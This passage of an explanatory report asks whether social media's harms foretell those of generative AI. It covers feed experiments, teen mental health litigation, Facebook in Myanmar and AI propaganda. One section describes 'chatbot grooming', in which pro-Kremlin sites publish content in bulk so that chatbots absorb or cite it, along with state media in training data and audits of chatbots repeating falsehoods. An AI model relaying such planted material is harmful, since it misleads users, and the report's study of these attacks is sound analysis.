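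Two of these three studies share authors, and none is a randomised experiment. Their findings still support one another well, because each study uses a different source of variation: outages, a founder's university contacts and a change in the law. The studies cover places and groups where hostility was already high, and they don't show that social media makes a tolerant town violent.

### Political hostility

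*Affective polarisation* means dislike of the other party's supporters, which can grow even if people's views on policy stay the same. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The largest experiments on social media and polarisation took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues gave a random selection of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or cut content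 from like-minded sources by about a third didn't detectably change polarisation either.

These results rule out a large, quick effect of changing one person's feed. There are several reasons not to read more into them:

- Meta took emergency steps around the election to reduce misinformation in its ordinary feed. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked one.
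- Participants had used the platforms for years. Three months may be too short to undo whatever the ranked feed had already done.
- Everyone else's feed stayed the same. If ranking leads politicians and newspapers to be nastier, people with a chronological feed still live among nastier politicians and newspapers.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the second objection without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Turning the ranked feed off did not change users' political views, as in the Meta experiments. But turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed made their views more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 7.4 points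 more likely to hold a negative view of President Zelenskyy.

The difference seems to come from whom people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and some users began following conservative activists and kept following them after the researchers turned the ranking off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss the algorithm's earlier effects. However, only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed at the start, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may react to ranking differently from other people.

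Neither change affected how participants felt about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) did find such an effect. Its experiment targeted hostile posts instead of the whole ranking. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to check each post in their X feed for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices. A political post counted as hostile if it had at least four. For a week in summer 2024, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

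| Change to the feed | Where and when | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked to chronological | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Ranked to chronological | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Chronological to ranked | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | More conservative views, no change in feelings about the other party |
| Fewer hostile posts | X, 2024 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
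| More hostile posts | X, 2024 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |

Piccardi and colleagues note that two degrees is about how much Americans' feelings towards the other party had cooled over three years. It is still a small shift on a 100-degree scale, and the 95% range for the reduced-exposure group runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to nothing. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasts or builds up with years of use. Participants also reported less anger while scrolling through the calmer feed, but that difference was gone by the final survey.

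In the experiment on X, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Hiding the hostile posts didn't measurably reduce how much people used X, though the experiment could have missed a small drop. Platforms may therefore be able to show less hostility without losing much money, which makes their reluctance to do so harder to explain by advertising revenue alone.

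In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants' views on political issues became less polarised and they felt slightly better, but they also knew less about the news.

In a 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* review of 496 studies on digital media and democracy, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found a similar mixture of harms and benefits. Studies tended to link digital media to lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation, particularly in established democracies. They also linked it to greater political participation and knowledge, particularly in autocracies and new democracies. Most of the studies were correlational. Whether some of these effects are harmful also depends on the country, since people may lose trust in a corrupt government because they have learned something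 true about it.

### Young people's mental health

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), the best-known causal study, compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges still waiting. Mental health got worse where Facebook arrived, by about 0.085 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

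The main dispute is over whether this evidence applies to teenagers today. Students in 2004 were adults using a website on a computer, and for most of the period the site had no news feed. Instagram on a 13-year-old's phone could be much worse for mental health, or could affect it differently.

Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. In a 2019 analysis of large surveys, Orben and Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being between adolescents. An average association that small can hide serious harm to a minority, but it is hard to reconcile with screens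 being the main cause of most teenagers' unhappiness. The evidence therefore supports the claim of some harm much better than it supports blaming social media for the national trend.

#### The verdicts of 2026

Courts have gone further than the research. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood, and awarded her $6 million. *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that half the award was punitive damages and that Meta owed 70% of the total. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, MediaPost, 2026), and Meta has appealed.

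This was the first of thousands of similar cases to reach trial. The second ended without a verdict on either Meta or Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Meta settled with both teenagers in October and Snap settled in November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The largest sum came from another set of cases, which Meta settled in August with nearly every US state and territory for up to $18 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Meta also agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers.

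A verdict is weak evidence about the general effect of social media. The Los Angeles jury decided whether two companies had been negligent towards one woman, and it heard only the evidence the two sides chose to present. A settlement may reflect the cost and risk of a trial more than the strength of the science. Meta replied that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). That is a fair point about national trends, but it doesn't rebut the claim that particular features, such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds, harmed a particular child.

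### Were the harms unforeseen?

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why actions have effects that nobody planned. People may lack the knowledge to predict the effects, which Merton called ignorance. They may make an error, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Or they may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider the other effects, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest". He added that unforeseen effects need not be bad, and the gains in political participation fit this point.

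Merton's third cause differs in kind from the first two. A company needs better research if it can't know about a harm, but it needs a reason to act if it could know and is too busy growing to find out, or if it knows and carries on. Social media provides examples of all three situations, sometimes within the same case.

In 2004, Facebook's founders had little reason to expect that their college directory would make students more depressed, and even less reason to expect that an army would use it against a minority in Myanmar, where hardly anyone was online. Merton called this kind of unforeseen consequence ignorance. By the time Facebook expanded in Myanmar, his category of error fits better, because methods that worked elsewhere worked badly there. Much of the country typed in Zawgyi, a non-standard encoding of Burmese script, which made hateful posts harder to detect automatically and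 harder for users to report.

People had repeatedly warned Facebook since 2013, according to *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation from August 2018. In 2015, two years before the expulsions, David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who had worked in Myanmar, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters about how people were using the platform to stir up hatred. About a dozen Facebook staff attended in person. Even UN investigators struggled to get a response when they reported calls for the murder of a human rights worker, according to The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times* (2018).

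The day after the Reuters investigation appeared, Facebook said it had been "too slow" to act in Myanmar, according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*. By November it had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages. Of the hate speech it acted on there, the share it found before anyone reported it rose from 13% in late 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018. That figure excludes the hate speech Facebook missed, and Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* describes 232 more recent Facebook posts that international law would allow or require a state to restrict. Still, the improvement shows that Facebook could have done much more in 2015 with technology and staff within its reach.

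#### What Facebook's own research said

The documents that Haugen gave to journalists, Congress and the US financial regulator show what Facebook's staff had learned about other harms. A 2019 slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. The researchers asked girls what they thought Instagram did to them, so the findings can't establish the cause, but they did give the company a specific reason to investigate further.

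Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a clearer case of error turning into neglect. Facebook said it wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching video. Its researchers then found that the change was rewarding outrage, and some European political parties told the company that the change was pushing them towards more negative messages. According to the *Washington Post*, the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry-face reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook kept giving that reaction extra weight for some time and did not cut the weight to zero until September 2020.

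Some Facebook executives had thought in general terms about the trade-off between connecting people and the harm that could result. In a 2016 memo that BuzzFeed News later published, Andrew Bosworth, a vice president, argued that connecting people was worth it even if someone died in an attack planned with the company's tools. He said afterwards that he didn't agree with the memo and had meant to start a debate.

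A judge reached a similar conclusion about privacy in October 2026, when he ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users. He found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The case arose from Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million profiles. Reports conflict on whether the case also covers hate speech. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists hate speech among the subjects of the 26 false statements, but Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, writes that jurors rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. Meta says it will appeal.

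#### Which warnings count?

The warnings that came true are easy to pick out in hindsight, but critics also made many that have held up less well. Cass Sunstein in *Republic.com* (2001) and Eli Pariser in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) feared that personalised media would seal people off from opposing views. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of such bubbles, and showing Facebook users less like-minded content did not reduce polarisation. Sunstein and Pariser may have been right to worry about polarisation but wrong about how it would happen, in which case a company that responded by showing people more opposing views might not have reduced it.

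It is fair to say that a company ignored a harm only if the warning was specific, reached people who could act on it, and came early enough to prevent the harm. The warnings about Myanmar meet all three conditions. Instagram's research on body image meets the first two, but millions of teenagers were already using the app by then, so acting on it could only have limited the harm. The early warnings about polarisation were not specific enough.

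Facebook already had an accurate forecast for Myanmar but lacked a strong reason to act on it, so better forecasting would have made little difference. The Rohingya suffered most of the harm from the delay, and they had almost no influence over the company's revenue or over the government that might have regulated it.

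## Which effects of generative models did the early warnings miss?

The forecasts of 2019 to 2023 mostly described hidden operators who would fill social media with machine-written text. Forecasters paid little attention to propaganda that reaches people through a chatbot's answers or to politicians who post obvious fakes under their own names, both of which are now common. They expected spam and factual errors but mostly treated these as separate from propaganda. People have since dismissed real evidence as fake, as one early warning predicted.

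### Chatbot grooming

*Chatbot grooming* means publishing material in bulk so that chatbots will absorb or cite it. Developers may collect the material as training text, which changes the model, or a chatbot may find it while searching the web to answer a question. Carl Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, points out that planting pages for search works immediately and without changing the model.

Most of the suspicion has fallen on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The network published about 3.6 million articles on 150 web domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports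 that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. Wikipedia contributors have also cited Pravda pages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, and these citations give the material another way into training text.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. It connects this result to John Mark Dougan, the reported owner of DC Weekly, who had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

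Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones and had confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site, all in reply to very specific questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. They blamed *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up unreliable ones.

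The result is good evidence that the network had not changed what chatbots generally assert about the war. It is weaker evidence against grooming through search, because a planted page is most likely to be found when no other page covers its topic. A propagandist can also create such a void by inventing an event, since no honest outlet will have covered it.

Three audits from 2026 show how much the choice of questions matters. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 recent falsehoods that NewsGuard had already debunked. According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), the British think tank Demos used lurid claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU sanctions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation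 Index looked for claims with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Audit | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard | Six popular chatbots | About three-quarters of answers debunked the claim |
| Demos | Five models, 3,000 answers | 52% rejected the claim, 16.6% treated it as true or as a fair part of the debate, and 30.9% left out that the source was under sanctions |
| GDI | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, 128 answers each | About 70% repeated the claim |

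A chatbot can repeat a claim in order to question it. Of the answers that repeated a claim in GDI's test, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, the replies ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes. The Demos figures may exaggerate what ordinary users see. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that was never part of the public ChatGPT and that the company has since retired.

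GDI also tried hiding 191 suspect sites from Claude. The sites almost disappeared from its search results, but its answers agreed with the claims about as often as before. The test compared only 34 matched answers, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

New lies about famous people also start out in a data void. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the operation behind CopyCop. The next morning, Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation, according to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Brandt writes that the operators may not have been targeting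 chatbots.

Google told NPR that questions like the ones in its test are rare. Outsiders can't check this because the companies publish too little about what people ask. But it would be surprising if few people asked a chatbot whether a video with that many viewers was true.

By 2017, security researchers had described *data poisoning*, the planting of misleading material in training text. But the forecasts of propaganda treated models mainly as tools for writing it and largely overlooked that models could also deliver it. This is understandable, since almost all of the forecasts predate ChatGPT.

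### State media in the training text

Governments can influence chatbots without intending to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of Chinese training text with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with that news, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the copied text in the collection.

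To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained an open-weight Llama model on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The model was small and old and had been trained on little Chinese text, so it was probably easy to shift. The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons.

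Chinese writing may be more favorable to China for reasons other than state control, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone. They believe the influence so far has been unintentional, but that governments now have a reason to seek it. Messing, one of the team, has since found that newer models complete state media phrases from memory more often than the older ones did.

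Publishers that block AI companies from copying their work may be making the propaganda problem worse. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, in a large collection of English web text. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mostly from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web text. These figures use 2025 ratings of state control for every year, but with the 2022 ratings the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

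The main forecasts seem to have missed that honest publishers would withdraw their text from training data while propagandists kept theirs freely available. The shift may matter little for most questions in English, since state media of all kinds made up 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. In Uyghur, which has far less text online, they made up 17.8%.

Chatbots also find state media by searching. ISD put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots, and nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. A chatbot can refer to an outlet without endorsing it, and some questions are about what the Russian government says.

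### Chatbots as news sources

Roughly half of American adults now use chatbots, according to a Pew figure cited in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). Far fewer had used one for information about the 2026 election. Chatbots' answers can mislead people even when no propagandist is involved.

Leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Web search probably explains some of the rise, because chatbots that once declined to discuss recent news could now search for an answer and find a false one. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate had fallen to just over 28% by January 2026. That round used only ten false claims, so a few difficult ones could shift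 the result considerably.

These rates describe how chatbots handle falsehoods already circulating. Ordinary questions, such as when and how to vote, are easier. A chatbot can also fail to debunk a claim by refusing to answer. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese ones often declined to respond.

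Search engines are the fairer comparison, because people who don't ask a chatbot will often use one. NPR counted a search as failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By that measure, search engines failed more often than chatbots. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and people see those without choosing to consult an AI. NPR also reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries lacked support in the cited sources.

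Fact-checkers can fill some of the gaps. Morgan Wack told NPR that models may do much better on a false claim once articles debunking it enter their training text. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after writing about the claims.

Weidinger and colleagues included false answers among their 21 risks in 2021, so forecasters foresaw this effect. Their list covered only risks, so it left out the possibility that a chatbot would mislead people less often than the search page it replaces.

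### Fakes that hide nothing

*Slopaganda* combines "propaganda" with "slop", slang for low-quality AI-generated content. The word had already appeared in 1925 in the American weekly *The Pathfinder*, as a name for Hollywood gossip. Michał Klincewicz of Tilburg University and two colleagues used it for AI-generated propaganda in a 2025 paper, and Oxford University Press made it the Word of the Year for 2026.

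The term also covers secret campaigns, but many of the best-known examples appeared on official accounts. In October 2025, Donald Trump posted a video of himself in a fighter jet, dropping excrement on protesters. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, he posted a picture of himself as Jesus. Iran's embassy in Tajikistan later posted a video in which Jesus punches Trump. In all three cases, it was clear who had posted the material and that the scene was not real.

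Most covert operations fail because they don't reach an audience, but a president who makes such posts already has one. Supporters share them as jokes, opponents share them in anger and journalists report on them. An absurd picture can also spread a claim that some people take seriously. In September 2024 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee posted an AI image of Trump hugging a duck and a cat, with a caption about protecting Ohio's animals. The post relied on a false rumour that Haitian immigrants were eating pets there.

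It is less clear that slopaganda changes anyone's mind. Cartoonists have mocked politicians for centuries, and the people who enjoy these posts mostly seem to agree with them already. The posts can also backfire. Trump deleted the Jesus picture within hours, after Christians criticized it, and said he had thought it showed him as a doctor.

Political leaders' open use of generated propaganda is probably the clearest miss, because the most detailed forecasts were about covert operations. A platform rule against accounts that conceal their owners gives no reason to remove an account that a president runs openly.

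### Politics as a way to make money

Some people spread political falsehoods or hate speech only for the money. Advertisers pay more to reach Americans than to reach people in poorer countries, so someone in India or Kenya can earn more by making content for Americans than for people in their own country. They can use a generative model to write the English text and make the pictures.

A medical student in India made thousands of dollars a month from an invented American woman called Emily Hart, whose pictures he generated and sold on a subscription site. She attracted little attention until he gave her pro-Trump opinions. He also tried progressive opinions, but that audience quickly dismissed her as AI slop. His experience shows how a political message can come out of market research, though one man's case doesn't show that conservatives are easier to fool. Shortly before the 2024 US election,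 the BBC's Marianna Spring reported that some X users were earning thousands of dollars from posts that included election misinformation and AI images.

Nobody seems to have measured how much political falsehood comes from people who post it for money, or how it affects voters. These people aren't trying to elect a candidate, so they will switch sides or drop politics when something else pays better. The platforms' payment rules therefore probably affect them more than being exposed would.

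People were publishing fake news for profit before generative models could write it. In 2016 young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran fake American news sites for advertising money, and many found that pro-Trump stories earned the most. In 2019 OpenAI listed spam among its worries about GPT-2. Forecasters had the information to anticipate that people would use generative models for profit, but they concentrated on people who wanted to change opinions.

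### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the *liar's dividend* in a 2019 article on deepfakes. Once people know that convincing fakes are common, someone caught on a real recording can gain by calling it fake. The liar doesn't have to make a deepfake, and public warnings about deepfakes make the excuse more plausible.

In August 2024, for example, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and several news organisations had filmed them. A similar claim about a recording of a private conversation would be harder to disprove, because there would be few witnesses.

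Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real politician's embarrassing statement and then read an invented response from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back some support when participants had read about the statement, but had little or no effect when they had watched it on video.

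The result for text is stronger, but it is weaker evidence about generative models, because politicians were already calling written reports "fake news" before these models existed. Video is the better test of what Chesney and Citron feared from deepfakes, and the liar's dividend for video was close to zero. However, the experiments took place before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence. Viewers who have since seen many such videos may be more likely to believe a politician who calls a real video fake.

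## Is social media a good guide to what generative models will do?

Social media is a fairly good guide to how AI companies will behave, but a poor guide to which harms will follow. The two technologies are also more connected than the comparison implies, because most machine-written propaganda still depends on social media to reach an audience.

### The comparison as an argument

People who draw the comparison usually reason like this:

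1. Social media spread quickly because companies were competing to make money from it.
2. It did harm that few people had planned for.
3. By the time the harm was clear, social media was too entrenched to change easily.
4. Generative models share the causes of that harm.
5. They will therefore probably do similar harm, and society will again react late.

The best-known version of the comparison is *The A.I. Dilemma*, a March 2023 talk by Harris and Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. They called social media humanity's first contact with AI, because "curation AI" chose what people saw, and called generative models, or "creation AI", the second. They said humanity had lost the first contact, although the engineers meant no harm. In their account, companies raced for attention, and no single company could end the race by dropping out. Childhood,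 journalism and elections then became so entangled with social media that it was hard to regulate. Harris and Raskin expected companies to race next for intimacy with users, and thought the company whose chatbot was closest to the user would win.

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, a 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier name five attributes that social media and AI share: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They thought each attribute could do good or ill. They also saw one big difference, which is that "it's not too late" to avoid repeating social media's mistakes with AI.

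Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, is most worried about the chatbots that teenagers treat as friends. She told El País in June 2026 that many of social media's problems would repeat unless the public debate extended to these chatbots.

The second premise needs a correction. Few people planned for the harm, but Facebook had specific warnings about Myanmar and lacked a strong reason to act on them. This helps the proponents, because it means knowing about the dangers of AI won't be enough to prevent them. The argument then depends mostly on the fourth premise.

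### Do generative models share the causes?

Generative models have spread fast. According to Harris and Raskin, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with a chatbot each week.

Advertising in chatbots was only a prediction when Sanders and Schneier wrote about it. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first trial on 9 February 2026, for American adults using the free version or the cheap "Go" subscription. Less than 200 days after launch, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once called the idea dystopian. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites estimates from early 2025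 that only about 5% of users paid for ChatGPT, which probably explains much of the change of mind.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations stay private. TechSpot's *ChatGPT getting ads soon* adds that no ads appear in conversations about health or politics. OpenAI set these rules and can change them.

Still, OpenAI also sells subscriptions and business services, whereas most social networks depend on advertising. Business customers want answers they can rely on. Each reply uses computing power, so heavy use by subscribers on a fixed fee costs the company money. Ads weaken this incentive to limit use because a longer conversation has room for more of them.

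AI companies may also be competing for something different from what social media companies compete for. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Harris said that AI companies were racing for technological dominance and that many were not yet profitable. Such a race gives a company a reason to release products too early, but less reason to provoke outrage than a social media company has.

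There is more reason to worry about surveillance with chatbots than there was with social media. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, makes this point in the most recent comparison of the two (Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*). A social network might infer from the pictures someone likes that they have a dog, but people tell a chatbot about their lives directly, including their illnesses and secrets.

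Virality carries over much less well. Nobody else sees a conversation with a chatbot unless the user posts it. Grok is an exception because it replies publicly on X. When Sanders and Schneier explain how AI would contribute to virality, they mostly describe models producing falsehoods that then spread on social media.

Lock-in also works differently for chatbots. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, so a group has to leave together. A chatbot user can leave alone, but loses whatever the chatbot has learned about them. Sanders and Schneier (2025) suggest in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that regulators could require companies to let users take this information elsewhere. That might do little to help someone leave a particular companion they feel attached to. Haugen told El País that Character.ai, a site for conversations with invented characters, boasted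 of a median use of two hours a day.

Monopoly is the weakest of the five parallels with social media. Generative models mostly lack the network effects that made Facebook dominant, and in 2024 Sanders and Schneier themselves described how the success of open-source AI had startled the big companies. But competition doesn't solve the propaganda problem, because propagandists can use open-weight models to avoid being monitored.

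### Production and distribution

Before social media, anyone could make up a story, but reaching a million people with it usually took a newspaper or a broadcaster. Social media let other people distribute stories at that scale, whereas generative models change who can produce them, which was already easier than distributing them.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023) that distribution had always been the bottleneck for disinformation, and that generative AI lowered bad actors' costs without giving them new capabilities. Later evidence mostly supports them. Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, found in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, although researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. DiResta thinks AI can improve the quality of campaigns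 as well as increase their quantity, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion (*Production, Persuasion, and Power*, 2026).

Whether producing more propaganda matters depends on how a platform chooses what to show. Suppose a user looks at 300 posts a day and one in every 1,000 available posts is propaganda. If the platform picked posts at random, the user would see propaganda about once every three days, or about three times a day if propagandists posted ten times as much. A feed ranked by engagement would show very few of the additional posts if people ignored them. But a propagandist could use a model to write hundreds of versions, find the one that people respond to and let the ranking algorithm spread it.

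This is the proponents' best reply, and Haugen makes a similar point about moderation. She told Xinhua that operators can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past a platform's rules. Cheap production can therefore make distribution somewhat easier, though a post that gets past a moderator still has to reach readers.

Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind CopyCop, shows how the two technologies combine. Researchers at Clemson University traced its fabricated stories about President Zelenskyy through social media and into people's Google searches. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) explains that such operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. The Clemson study weakens the objection that propaganda fails if it persuades nobody, but not the point about distribution, because the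 stories spread through social media first.

If generative models depend on social media in this way, their effect will depend partly on how well platforms are run. Haugen told El País that the situation may be worse than when she leaked the documents. She said that Elon Musk cut safety staff at X without suffering for it, and that other companies followed. Meta staff say that the company's replacement of human moderators with AI has been "a mess", and that some teams have only half their former staff (Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replies that in its tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both could be true, since the staff complained especially about languages other than English and difficult cases, and a good average can hide poor performance on those.

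Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026) gives Haugen's view that the main danger of social media is how companies design the platforms, rather than bad speech. If she is right, a larger supply of bad speech matters mainly where a platform's design spreads it, which is close to what the critics say.

Chatbots and AI search summaries combine production and distribution by writing an answer and delivering it to the person who asked. The comparison with social media is more direct for these products because one company controls both what people read and how it reaches them.

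### Are people better prepared this time?

Social media companies enjoyed years of goodwill. Big technology companies were among the most trusted institutions until the mid-2010s, according to *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*. AI met more suspicion from the start, as Sanders agreed in an interview for Marketplace's *What do generative AI and social media have in common?*. OpenAI warned about propaganda in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, six months after the release, senators of both parties said that Congress must not repeat its mistakes with social media (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023, *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight*).

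Proponents can answer that a warning changes little unless someone has a reason to act on it. For example, Altman disliked the idea of ads in ChatGPT, but OpenAI introduced them anyway.

Lawsuits may provide a better reason. Haugen told El País that OpenAI faced wrongful-death suits within about three years of releasing ChatGPT, while Instagram went close to 15 years without serious legal consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that markets can reward safety when it is clear who caused the harm and the law holds them liable, as in aviation. They use social media as an example of what happens when those conditions aren't met, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

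By that test, companion chatbots look more like aircraft than propaganda does. After a death, the family may have a record of everything the chatbot wrote, and a single company ran the chatbot. Propaganda passes from an anonymous operator through a model and a platform to thousands of people, and it harms each of them slightly, if at all. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to make chatbots safer for their users than to stop people from using models for propaganda.

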